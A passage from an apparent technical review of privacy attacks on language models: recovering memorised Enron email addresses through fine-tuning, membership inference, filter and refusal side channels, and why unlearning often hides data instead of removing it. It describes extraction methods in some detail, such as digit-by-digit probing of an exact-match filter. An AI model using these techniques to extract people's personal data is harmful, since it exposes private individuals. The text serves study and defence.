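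The questions included no email addresses. Before and after the training, the researchers asked each model for the addresses of 200 people whose emails appear in the Enron collection, excluding addresses that a model could easily guess from the name. They also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, to see whether the model was just producing more plausible guesses. In a separate test, they asked for a list of Enron addresses without naming anyone.

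| Model | Share of the 200 addresses recovered | Real addresses listed without a name | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.005 → 0.050 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.050 → 0.135 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.155 → 0.370 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

After further training, the number of people whose addresses were recovered from DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 31 to 74, while recovery of invented addresses stayed at zero. When the model listed addresses freely, the share of real ones hardly changed, from 82.0% to 82.2%. The extra addresses therefore came from memory.

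The figures come from each model's best point in training, so they somewhat overstate the effect. The training data was also a little closer to personal information than the paper's title suggests, since one of its example questions is about a named person's birthday. Practice at recalling facts about people may have helped the model recall their addresses.

A developer could easily miss the change before releasing an update, because two obvious checks, of the model's abilities and its refusal rate, might not reveal it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a 60-question sample of a standard knowledge test stayed within its usual range. DeepSeek's refusal rate, which doesn't measure whether answers are correct, did not change. The model answered about 91% of the time both before and after the training, but more of those answers contained the right address afterward.

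To detect whether further training has recovered suppressed text, the developer has to compare the model's answers with real records after every update. Zhang and Mireshghallah could do this because the Enron emails are public, but a developer is unlikely to have, for example, a list of everyone whose phone number appears in a club newsletter.

DeepSeek's low refusal rate also limits what we can conclude from the result about privacy rewards. Before the trivia training, the model usually tried to answer and got the address wrong, so refusals were not protecting most of the addresses. The training improved its recall. In Qwen3-8B, which refused far more often, the number of people whose address was revealed rose only from one to ten. But Qwen3-8B is a smaller model and probably memorised fewer addresses to begin with, so its refusals may not explain the small increase. Nobody has run the trivia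 training on a model that had first received a privacy reward.

The evidence also comes from one collection of emails and one type of data. Researchers have copied and studied the Enron emails for two decades, so those emails probably appear in training data much more often than a typical person's contact details. The study did not test phone numbers, home addresses, medical facts, or any language other than English. The largest model showed the largest increase, but the three models differ in design and training data as well as size.

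### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

The strongest control is to give the same further training to a model that has never seen the protected records. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Sleeping Secrets*, using six small models of up to four billion parameters. They first trained the models on names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then on unrelated Wikipedia text. After the Wikipedia training, direct questions recovered the addresses less often.

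The attacker in this study had the resulting model's weights but no real addresses. All the new training examples came from the model's own guesses. Training on them still raised the share of target addresses that the models could produce by 6 to 21 percentage points. The increase remained substantial when the examples were about different people and included none of the target addresses.

The researchers trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that could be attached to another copy of a model. The adapters raised recovery of the target addresses from 42% to 63% in a model that had been trained on those addresses, but produced no gain in a matching model that had not. The adapters therefore did not contain the addresses, and the gain depended on the model's earlier training.

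This is good evidence that further training can recover stored personal data that the new training examples don't contain. But the effect was much weaker when the researchers paired names with random answers, which is closer to the case of Varnham's phone number. It was also weaker after one method of unlearning. The ideal calculation with two opposite rewards assumes that the correct digits stay more probable than the wrong ones throughout. In small models, at least, arbitrary details seem harder to recover than this assumption implies.

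### Can providers screen or forbid further training?

A company that keeps its weights private can decline to offer fine-tuning. Customers can then only send prompts and read answers, which is where refusal training is strongest. Nasr and colleagues could not have fine-tuned GPT-3.5 without OpenAI's service, and they needed special research access to fine-tune GPT-4. A ban on fine-tuning mostly hurts customers with legitimate reasons to adapt a model.

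Screening the training examples is less disruptive, but it is hard to know what to look for. A screen might catch a file full of email addresses or passages already known to be memorised, but a provider would have no obvious reason to reject Virginia Woolf's novels or a set of trivia questions. Nasr and colleagues expected the fine-tuning attack to be harder to fix than the unusual prompt, unless providers made significant changes to their fine-tuning services.

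The provider has better options after the training, because the retrained copy still runs on its machines. It can test the copy on text that the original is known to have memorised, limit the number of questions and filter the answers, as Google did for some of the books in the Gemini experiments. A filter could block anything that looks like a phone number, though it would also block a restaurant's number. With these controls, a privacy reward may protect adequately against customers even though the data is still in the weights.

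None of these controls applies to a model with open weights. DeepSeek has published the weights of V3.1, and *Whack-a-Mole* trained it through another company's service. A licence can forbid such training, but the developer cannot see what happens on someone else's hardware. The attacker in *Sleeping Secrets* needs only the weights and a general idea of what the records look like. An attacker can also try many training sets and keep whichever works best, while the developer would have to anticipate all of them before release.

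A ban on outside training doesn't protect against the effects of the developer's own updates. Developers keep training their models to be more accurate, commonly by rewarding correct answers to factual questions. The trivia result suggests that such an update could unintentionally make memorised addresses easier to extract. Applying the privacy reward again at the end of each update would probably restore much of the suppression, but someone would have to use real records to check this for every new version.

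A differentially private model needs no such check, because its guarantee still holds after any update that doesn't use the protected records again. Deleting the newsletter before pretraining would also give lasting protection. If no other document contained Varnham's number, the model could learn it later only from new training data that included it.

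## Telling whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference does the most harm when the fact that someone's record was in the training data is itself private. Suppose an addiction clinic trained a model on letters from 100 patients. An insurer has copies of 10,000 medical letters that its customers wrote, and wants to know which ones the clinic used, because the people who wrote those letters must be the clinic's patients.

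### How to score a record

The simplest form of membership inference measures the model's loss on the record. The loss is the average of −ln p over the record's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. A token with a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one with a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attacker guesses that records with a low loss were in the training data.

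A low loss alone doesn't show that a record was in the training data, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Suppose the clinic's model has a loss of 1.8 on a standard request for an appointment and 3.1 on a rambling account of a relapse. Going by loss alone, the appointment request would seem more likely to have been in the training data. But a reference model that never trained on the clinic's data has losses of 1.7 and 3.4. The clinic's model is slightly worse than the reference model at predicting the appointment request and clearly better at predicting the account of the relapse, so the clinic's model is more likely to have trained on the account.

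One reference model can't show whether a difference of 0.3 is unusual. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of them train on any given letter. Suppose the loss on the relapse letter averages 3.1 in the models trained on it and 3.4 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed, a loss of 3.1 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely from a model trained on the letter as from one that wasn't.

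Researchers often summarise an attack by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of members found against the share of non-members wrongly flagged. The AUC equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC is an average, it can hide what matters to the insurer.

An attack that finds 90% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members is right 90% of the time on an even mix of the two. But among the insurer's 10,000 letters, it would flag 90 of the clinic's 100 and 990 others, so only 8% of the flagged writers would be patients. A second attack finds 10% of members and wrongly flags one non-member in 10,000. It is right only 55% of the time on an even mix, but it would flag ten of the clinic's letters and about one other, so the insurer could act on that list with some confidence.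 For this reason, researchers now report the true-positive rate (the share of members found) at a false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. Differential privacy provably limits the true-positive rate at a given false-positive rate.

### Weak results on pretraining data

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against alarm. Earlier attacks on pretrained models had mostly done little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the attacks were weak or the models leaked little. Strong attacks need reference models, and pretraining even one takes a lot of compute. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and ran the LiRA attack with 128 of them at a time.

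They trained each model once through its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, as a developer might to get the most from a fixed computing budget. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was 0.553. A real attacker could rarely afford such an attack, so these figures are a rough upper limit for cheaper attacks in the same setting.

A few texts could still be much more exposed than the average, as in the insurer's case. Hayes and colleagues therefore looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA had marked most confidently as members of a 140-million-parameter model's training data. Only 713 were members, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, since half the pool were members. If only 1% of the pool had been members and LiRA had flagged members and non-members at the same rates, only about 2.5% of the flagged texts would have been members.

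Many individual predictions were also unstable. Retraining the model with the data in a different order could change a text from apparent member to apparent non-member.

Attacks worked better outside these typical conditions. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Over ten passes through the data, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Texts that came late in training were easier to identify than early ones, much as *Hubble* found for memorised biographies.

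The study gives good reason to doubt claims that outsiders can easily tell what was in a large model's pretraining data, although the largest of these models is tiny by current standards and the study measured ordinary web pages, few of which contain anything as unusual as a random account number. Some of the more impressive claims come from tests that used old texts as members and texts newer than the model as non-members, so an attack could succeed by detecting the date. Hayes and colleagues note that attacks with an AUC of around 0.8 on such tests often did little better than chance when members and non-members came from the same source.

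### Attacks on fine-tuned models

The clinic's model is a different case, because the clinic would fine-tune a public model on a small set of letters. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack on such models that compares the fine-tuned model with the public one it came from, so the attacker needs no new reference models.

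The attack looks only at tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, meaning that its top prediction is some other token. When a model trains on a text, each step pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p. If the model already gives that token a probability of 95%, the push is 0.05. If it gives it 5%, the push is 0.95. Training therefore leaves its clearest trace on tokens the model finds difficult, and it may raise their probability a good deal without making them the top prediction. The score is

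EZ = total increase in log-probability / total decrease in log-probability,

summed over the wrongly predicted tokens. If the increases in a letter add up to 12 and the decreases to 4, the score is 3, which suggests membership. Increases of 8 and decreases of 7 give about 1.1, which is much less telling.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 three times over on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their attack found 66.3% of the members, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. At 0.1%, it found 14.0%, compared with 1.8%. With the insurer's letters, the 0.1% setting would flag about 14 patients and ten other people.

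The share of members an attack can find depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the model. The developer can change all the weights or use LoRA, which trains only a small adapter. The table shows the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 1% when the training data was news articles.

| Model | All weights trained | Adapter only (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
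| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the fully trained Llama 2, the attack still found 98.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, about 91% of the people the insurer flagged would be patients. Repetition explains only part of the contrast with pretraining, since the attack found 54.1% of members of GPT-2 XL's data after a single pass, at a 1% false-positive rate. Dataset size probably matters more. The datasets here contain at most 10,000 texts, compared with about seven million for the 140-million-parameter model that Hayes and colleagues studied.

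*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) supports the general finding with a different attack. It reports that the largest improvements after fine-tuning are poor evidence of membership, because they tend to occur on jargon that the whole dataset shares and so also appear in non-members from the same field. A few such words can dominate an average over the whole text. The attack instead compares the two models on many short stretches of text and counts how often the fine-tuned model does better, which limits the influence of any single extreme word. Across eleven datasets, it identified an average of 14.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 5.2% for the best existing attack.

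Both attacks need the token probabilities for a text that the attacker supplies. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses only the model's written answers. It gives the model the first half of a text, samples 50 continuations and measures how much of the real second half appears in them. On TÜLU, a family of assistants whose post-training examples are public, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for the plain loss. The non-members came from other instruction datasets, so differences in style between the datasets may account for some of this success.

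### Does membership lead to extraction?

A model that outputs an unguessable phone number must have had that number in its training data, so extraction can establish membership. But a record can be in the training data without the model ever outputting it. A model not trained on the relapse letter has a loss of 3.4 per token on a 50-token passage from it, which gives the passage a joint probability of e⁻¹⁷⁰. The clinic's model has a loss of 3.1 per token, which gives e⁻¹⁵⁵. Training has made the passage more than three million times as probable, and an attacker can detect that difference even though the passage is still too improbable for the model to output in practice.

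Hayes and colleagues found no correlation in practice between a record's risk of being identified as training data and its risk of being extracted. Of the 713 training records that LiRA identified correctly, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

An attacker who has several candidate answers might still use a membership score to choose among them. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave GPT-Neo the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and generated 20 possible continuations for each. Choosing the most probable continuation gave the exact original in about 51% of cases, and none of the more elaborate membership scores improved on that by more than about half a percentage point. They helped somewhat more with judging whether the chosen continuation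 was correct, where the best score had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.91, against 0.83 to 0.88 for probability alone.

Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails and tried to extract phone numbers by supplying the text that came before them. Of the numbers that appeared in only one training email, Llama 3.2 produced 33.5% and Qwen 2.5 produced 44.8%. With five copies, the figures were 73.6% and 94.4%. The probability the model assigned to a number separated correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91, so an attacker could often tell when an extraction had worked. Some of the numbers may already have been in the models' pretraining data or been easy to guess from the email.

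Both models were trained with LoRA, which had seemed protective in the membership tests. But those tests scored 128-token passages, and a phone number is just a few tokens that a model can learn only by storing them. A low membership score for a whole letter is therefore poor evidence that the phone number in it is safe.

### What refusal training changes

Refusal training changes how a model replies to questions. An attacker with access to token probabilities can instead supply the record and read the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. This doesn't require the model to generate a reply, so it has no opportunity to refuse.

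The earlier calculation of an ideal privacy reward makes this more precise. A penalty of 1 on every phone number multiplies the probability of each answer that contains one by the same factor, exp(−1/β)/Z. Now suppose the attacker supplies the words "The treasurer's number is" and perhaps some digits, so that only a phone number can follow. The probability of the next digit d after this beginning b is

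π(d | b) = [π₀(b, d) · exp(−1/β)/Z] / [π₀(b) · exp(−1/β)/Z] = π₀(d | b).

The penalty cancels, so although the model has become much less likely to begin such an answer, each digit is exactly as probable as before once it has begun. If the original model gave each digit of Tilda Varnham's number a probability of 90%, the loss is still 0.11 per digit, compared with 2.30 for a model that has never seen the number. Real training could change these probabilities, but the reward does not favor such a change.

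Refusals should help more against an attack that relies on written answers, because the attacker has nothing to compare when a model declines to continue a letter. Nobody seems to have published a membership test for pretraining data on one model before and after refusal training. The results of Hallinan and colleagues allow an indirect comparison, since they tested two chat versions of GPT-3.5 and the instruct version, which OpenAI had not trained for conversation. The table shows the AUC of their text-only attack.

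| Members and non-members | Instruct version | Chat versions |
|---|---|---|
| Famous books; books from after 2023 | 0.91 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries | 0.64 | 0.59 and 0.58 |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023 | 0.62 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| The same, with non-members from after March 2024 | 0.65 | 0.67 and 0.68 |

The chat versions leaked less on two tests and slightly more on the other two. Only the test with two versions of the same summaries partly removes the date as a clue. The chat versions leaked less on that test, but even 0.64 is a weak result, and the models may differ in more than their chat training.

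GPT-4o had an AUC of only 0.55 on the same test. Hallinan and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models protect privacy better, and they may be right. But the test may also be too hard, because a model trained on data up to late 2023 has probably seen several later versions of each summary, some of them close to the supposed non-member. GPT-4o scored 0.83 on the last test in the table, which lacks this test's safeguard.

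Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) uses DPO and GRPO against attacks that try to learn a fact about a whole dataset, such as what share of a clinic's patients are women. The attacker estimates the share from text the model generates, and the defence trains the model to generate text with a different share. Output training suits this problem because the attack depends entirely on outputs, but the defence doesn't address whether a particular patient's letter was in the data.

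*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It supplements ordinary DPO training with pairs that favour privacy-preserving answers, and tracks the probability the model assigns to the endings of planted test strings. However, its membership test uses a method designed for preference data, so it applies to records used in post-training, not pretraining.

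Those later records are at risk too. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested whether an attack on models after DPO training could distinguish 1,000 preference examples in the training data from 1,000 outside it. Fine-tuning with differential privacy did not sufficiently protect the examples. When the models were trained on synthetic examples generated under differential privacy, the attack did little better than guessing.

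A record's membership in the training data can leak even when only the scorer sees the record. *Leaky Students* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which a student model learns from feedback on its own answers. Reference answers guide the feedback but are not part of the student's training input. The student's fresh answers still revealed membership, including in cases where the loss on the reference answer did not, and attackers could detect it from text alone. Training a LoRA adapter with differential privacy reduced the attack's success to near chance, but the student improved less. Nobody has repeated this with a privacy reward, but its scorer can pass on information about a record in much the same way.

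### Filters that identify what they block

A protection's own behaviour can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of leak a side channel because it comes from the system around the model. Its main example is a filter that stops a model from writing anything that matches the model's training data. Any passage the system writes was therefore not in that data. If the system fails to write a passage that the model would certainly have produced without the filter, the filter probably blocked it because it was in the data.

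They tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with such a filter, using successive changes to a popular open-source program. With the filter on, Copilot could write all the code they tested from after October 2021, so they concluded that its training data ended around then. The filter's details were secret, and it also seemed to block approximate matches, which caused some errors for older code.

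A reliable membership test can even be used to extract training data. Suppose an exact filter covers the newsletter, and an outsider knows the words before Varnham's number. Testing one digit at a time takes at most 70 guesses, compared with up to ten million for the whole number at once. Debenedetti and colleagues used a similar method to recover hundreds of private cryptographic keys from a public model's training data. The method works even if the model hasn't memorised the keys, because the filter checks guesses against the data itself. For the same reason, adding such a filter to a differentially private model would undo the model's privacy guarantee.

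Deduplication can cause a related problem, even though it usually improves privacy. If an attacker can plant near-copies of a record in the training data, deduplication may delete them only when the real record is also there. The attacker can then infer that the record was in the training data if the model shows no sign of having trained on the copies. A differential privacy guarantee calculated after deduplication doesn't cover this, because one person's record can change which other records the model trains on. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, since duplicates are the greater danger in practice.

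Google's filter for Gemini has revealed more. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports that when Gemini 2.5 Pro was about to reproduce a book, the service often returned an empty answer with a notice that named the book and gave the start and end positions of the match. These notices named *Twilight*, *The Kite Runner* and *Sapiens*, among other books. The researchers infer that Google keeps copies of these books for comparison. That is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that Gemini trained on those copies, since a company could also block books it had never used. The notices show which books are on the filter's list, which is evidence of what was in the training data only to the extent that the two match.

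### Refusals that identify whom they protect

Training a model to refuse a list of questions can leave a recognisable pattern, even though the model has no list to consult when it answers. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, tried to discover which questions a model had learned to refuse. They tested three unlearning methods, including DPO, on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The attacker saw only written answers and did not have the original model or the forget set, but did have questions from the data that the model was supposed to keep. The attack combined names and typical wordings from these questions and concentrated on names that drew unusual refusals.

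The attack identified the right target in every run with one forgotten person or pair. On TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, it used 5,000 questions to pick the forgotten author out of 223. Asking the same number of random questions succeeded in 18.5% of runs. The attack then reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark, although a third or more of the questions it proposed were wrong. A language model judged the matches by topic, so a reconstructed question could be worded differently from the original.

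The attack succeeded even when models scored well on forgetting. In one combination of method and benchmark, the model's answers shared no words with the forgotten ones, yet the attack reconstructed 96.1% of the questions. The questions themselves may be sensitive. Au and colleagues give the example of a clinical assistant trained to suppress the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it refuses only questions that combine that patient with that treatment, the refusal reveals the link.

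Broader refusals make the search harder but don't necessarily hide the target. On a benchmark about relations between pairs, the models also refused questions about neighbouring pairs, and an exhaustive search then ranked the wrong pair first in 11% of runs. The adaptive attack still found the right pair every time. When two people had been forgotten, it always ranked both above everyone else but sometimes misjudged how many had been forgotten.

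The attack works only if the pool includes the right name. A stranger would be unlikely to include Tilda Varnham, but the insurer could use its customer list. The study didn't test RULE, whose refusals should be easier to detect because they include the person's name.

A filter that checks the training data can expose any record in it, down to the exact digits, even if the model never memorised them. A learned refusal usually reveals only that the developer wanted to protect a certain person or topic, and only for those in the forget set. The filter stays on the company's servers, where the company can correct it in an afternoon. The refusal is part of the weights, so anyone with a copy can study it indefinitely and read the probabilities behind it, including the unusually low probability of the true number if training penalised only that number.

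Neither reveals whose numbers were in the training data if it treats all private numbers the same way. A learned refusal has to do this in practice even for people whose numbers the model has memorised.

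## Whether machine unlearning removes data or hides it

A developer who wants to remove a phone number from a model's weights, not only from its answers, can try machine unlearning. Researchers use the term both for retraining a model from scratch without the number and for half an hour of training on refusals, which may leave the number in the weights. The methods differ most in how anyone could verify that the data is gone.

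### Exact, certified and empirical unlearning

Exact unlearning gives the same distribution of models as training without the record. The simplest method is to delete the gardening club's newsletter and retrain, but this takes a great deal of computing to remove one phone number. Some systems therefore prepare for deletion by dividing up the training data or saving copies of the model during training, as *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) notes. If a developer trains 100 models on 100 parts of the data and combines their answers, deleting the newsletter means retraining only one of them. If the developer saved a copy of the model just before it reached the newsletter, training can resume from there without it. In both cases, nothing that remains has ever depended on the newsletter, so exact unlearning is easy to prove. But a language model trained on a hundredth of the data is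 much weaker, and a saved copy saves little computing if the newsletter came early in training.

Certified unlearning allows a small, proven difference from retraining. In the definition that *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses, every forget set F and every set S of possible models must satisfy

Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(D without F) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. A is the original training on the data D, U is the unlearning procedure, and R is a reference procedure that never sees F. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) traces the idea to work by Guo and colleagues in 2020 and points out that setting epsilon and delta to zero gives exact unlearning.

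The definition uses the inequality from differential privacy, but compares an unlearned model with one that never trained on the data. The guarantee also still holds after prompting and any further training that doesn't reuse the forgotten data. A model trained with differential privacy already meets the definition for any single record, so the developer can leave the model unchanged.

No comparable certificate exists for ordinary language models. The proofs usually assume a convex (bowl-shaped) training loss or a limit on each record's influence. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* states that they do not transfer to language models whose weights are all trainable. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results on small image classifiers, which took between 48 seconds and six minutes to process.

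*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) describes a limit on some proofs of certified unlearning. These proofs cover every possible starting model, including one with random weights. If a procedure with such a proof guaranteed an accurate model after T steps from any start, a developer could begin with random weights and have a fully retrained model in T steps, so unlearning would be no faster than retraining. The definition of certified unlearning does not require a proof to cover every start, so the limit applies only to this family of proofs.

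Nearly all unlearning of language models is empirical, meaning that it changes the trained model and relies on tests to judge the result. *The Unseen Threat* describes a compromise that compares the unlearned and retrained models on a quantity that an attacker might compute. This is much easier to check, but it covers only the chosen quantity.

Some researchers do not accept a model retrained without the data as the goal of unlearning. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites models that unlearned the Harry Potter novels but could still infer much of the story from sources such as Wikipedia. A model can also misbehave when its training data contains nothing objectionable, so retraining would have nothing to leave out. These are good reasons to control outputs when the unwanted knowledge follows from many documents. They are weaker for Varnham's number,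 because if the newsletter was the only source, a model retrained without it cannot infer the number.

### How the common methods change the weights

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. It takes text from the forget set and changes the weights to minimise

average of log π(x) over the forget set,

where π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. As in ordinary training, the push on a token is strongest when the token is improbable, so the method pushes harder as it succeeds. The logarithm has no lower limit either, and too much gradient ascent ruins the model. Developers therefore often combine it with ordinary training on a retain set, meaning data the model should keep. This combination is called gradient difference.

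Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less probable. Its loss can be written as

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where r is the text's current probability divided by its original probability. The push is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times that of gradient ascent, so the two start out equal. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the push has fallen to about 18% by the time the text is ten billion times less probable.

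Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) acts on the numbers that the model computes internally while it reads. If h is the internal state at a chosen layer, RMU minimises

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²,

where u is a fixed random direction, c and α are constants and h₀ is the original model's state. Text about the treasurer then produces something close to noise inside the model, while other text produces nearly the same state as before.

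A privacy reward gives the model no signal about a number that doesn't appear in the sampled answers. Gradient ascent and NPO train directly on text containing the number, so they can keep lowering its probability long after the model has stopped producing it. RMU goes further and interferes with the computation that leads to an answer. All three methods require the developer to train on the forget text or a good substitute. None of their objectives compares the model with one retrained without the data, so neither a low loss nor a high reward proves that the data has been removed.

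RULE and PURGE are called reinforcement unlearning, but they belong with the empirical methods. RULE trains a model to refuse, and PURGE trains it to avoid particular words. Zaradoukas and colleagues define exact unlearning in the usual way, but they have neither the original data nor a way to retrain on it. They therefore substitute two testable conditions, which require the model to perform about as well as before on data it should keep and on unseen data. An unchanged model meets both conditions perfectly, so only the benchmark tests whether the model has forgotten anything.

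### PURGE's membership scores

That benchmark, RWKU, includes a membership inference test. It scores text about the person to be forgotten, where higher is better, and other text that the model should still know, where lower is better. These are the results for Phi-3 Mini:

| Method | Text to be forgotten | Text to be kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.04 | 38.66 |
| In-context unlearning | 43.59 | 45.10 |
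| Gradient ascent | 40.25 | 38.73 |
| NPO | 44.75 | 39.50 |
| PURGE | 40.26 | 38.64 |

PURGE's membership inference score on the text to be forgotten rose by only 0.22, compared with 4.71 for NPO. By this test, the PURGE model is almost indistinguishable from the original model. Zaradoukas and colleagues nevertheless interpret PURGE's scores as a sign of effective unlearning that resists membership inference.

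In-context unlearning raised the score by 3.55, about 16 times as much as PURGE did, while only adding material to the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. A better score on this test therefore does not require removing any data from the model. The test also has no retrained model for comparison, so the score that removal would produce is unknown.

A score that doesn't change after unlearning doesn't prove that the data survived either, because the test may be too weak to detect removal. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried a common membership test on a model before and after unlearning. The AUC was 0.436 before and 0.424 after, both worse than guessing. The benchmark therefore left out this test and instead measured whether attackers could recover the personal data itself.

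### Training on some of the forgotten facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning removes the founding year, it should leave the same weights in either case, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

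I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where θ is the trained weights, Y is the true answer and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. By this standard, the unlearned weights should give no clue to whether Varnham's number ends in a 7 or an 8.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it with an attack. They choose facts that do not help to predict one another, such as the years of different twentieth-century events, and unlearn all of them. The attacker then trains the model on 628 of the facts and tests it on 157 others, which the training cannot supply. The result is a ratio:

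recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after the attack / original model's accuracy after the same training.

The study tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, mainly with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The attack still recovered most of the years when RMU was made strong enough to lower accuracy on the other material to 25%. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were guesses, but guessing alone would give a rate far below 88%.

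The results differed for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning shortly before. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the rate for the other two methods was under 35%, so fewer than 35% of the answers were correct. A model that had never learned the birth years reached up to 31.2% after the same attack, so there may have been little left to recover. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. An invented birth year, like a phone number, can't be predicted from anything else. But Varnham's number entered the model in pretraining, so it is unclear which of the two results would apply to it.

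PrivUn tests personal data directly and includes a retrained model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the Enron emails and some news articles, and trained another copy on the news alone. They applied 19 unlearning methods to the first copy, using a fifth of the personal records as the forget set. The attacker could ask for the records directly, put examples in the prompt, or train the model further on 50 examples. The table gives the share of records recovered, with a separate score for ordinary questions about the news.

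| Model or method | Direct question | Examples in the prompt | Further training | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 16.7% | 32.6% | 67.7% | 29.0 |
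| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

After further training, the recovery rate for gradient ascent was 87% of the way from the retrained model's rate to the original model's, although direct questions alone would suggest that the method had succeeded. For 15 of the 19 methods, further training recovered at least 50 percentage points more than direct questions did.

None of the 19 methods rewards sampled answers. DPO and "I don't know" training come closest, since both teach the model a replacement answer. Both leaked more than the original model under the same type of attack. The RMU model came close to the retrained model but lost most of its ability to answer questions about the news. The comparison is slightly uneven because the attack on RMU, DPO and gradient ascent used ten passes through the 50 examples, while the attack on the retrained model used three.

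Chen and colleagues also looked at people whose records were not in the forget set. Gradient ascent protected them as much as it protected people in the set, with 0.4% recovered through direct questions but 54.7% after further training. That helps a developer who cannot list everyone. It also suggests that the method mostly changed the model's general tendency to give out such details, since it could hardly have deleted records it was never given.

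In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), Yang, Kim and colleagues tested whether training on unrelated material could also bring facts back. They unlearned facts about celebrities in two three-billion-parameter models, then trained the models on 1,000 ordinary instruction-following examples. They report that the facts returned in most cases. However, the test included only questions that the unlearned model had got wrong, each with three possible answers, so a model that began guessing at random would get about 33% right. Most scores were between 14% and 33%. Only the Qwen model unlearned with gradient ascent scored clearly above chance, at 63.6%.

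Training on a tenth of the forgotten facts had a larger effect, raising accuracy on the remaining celebrity questions to 68.4% for gradient ascent on Llama, but only to 18.3% for NPO. On TOFU's fictional authors, the score for DPO rose from 19.6 to 87.4, close to the model's score of 90.4 before unlearning.

### Why the changes reverse so easily

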